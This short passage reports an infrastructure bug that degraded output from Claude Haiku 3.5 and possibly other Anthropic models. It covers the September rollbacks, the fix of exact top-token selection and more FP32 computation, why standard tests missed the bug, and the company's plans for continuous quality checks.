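Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. As a lasting fix, it switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and ran more of the operations in FP32, which made the service slightly less efficient.

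The bug was hard to find because whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's standard tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from faulty ones, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the live service.
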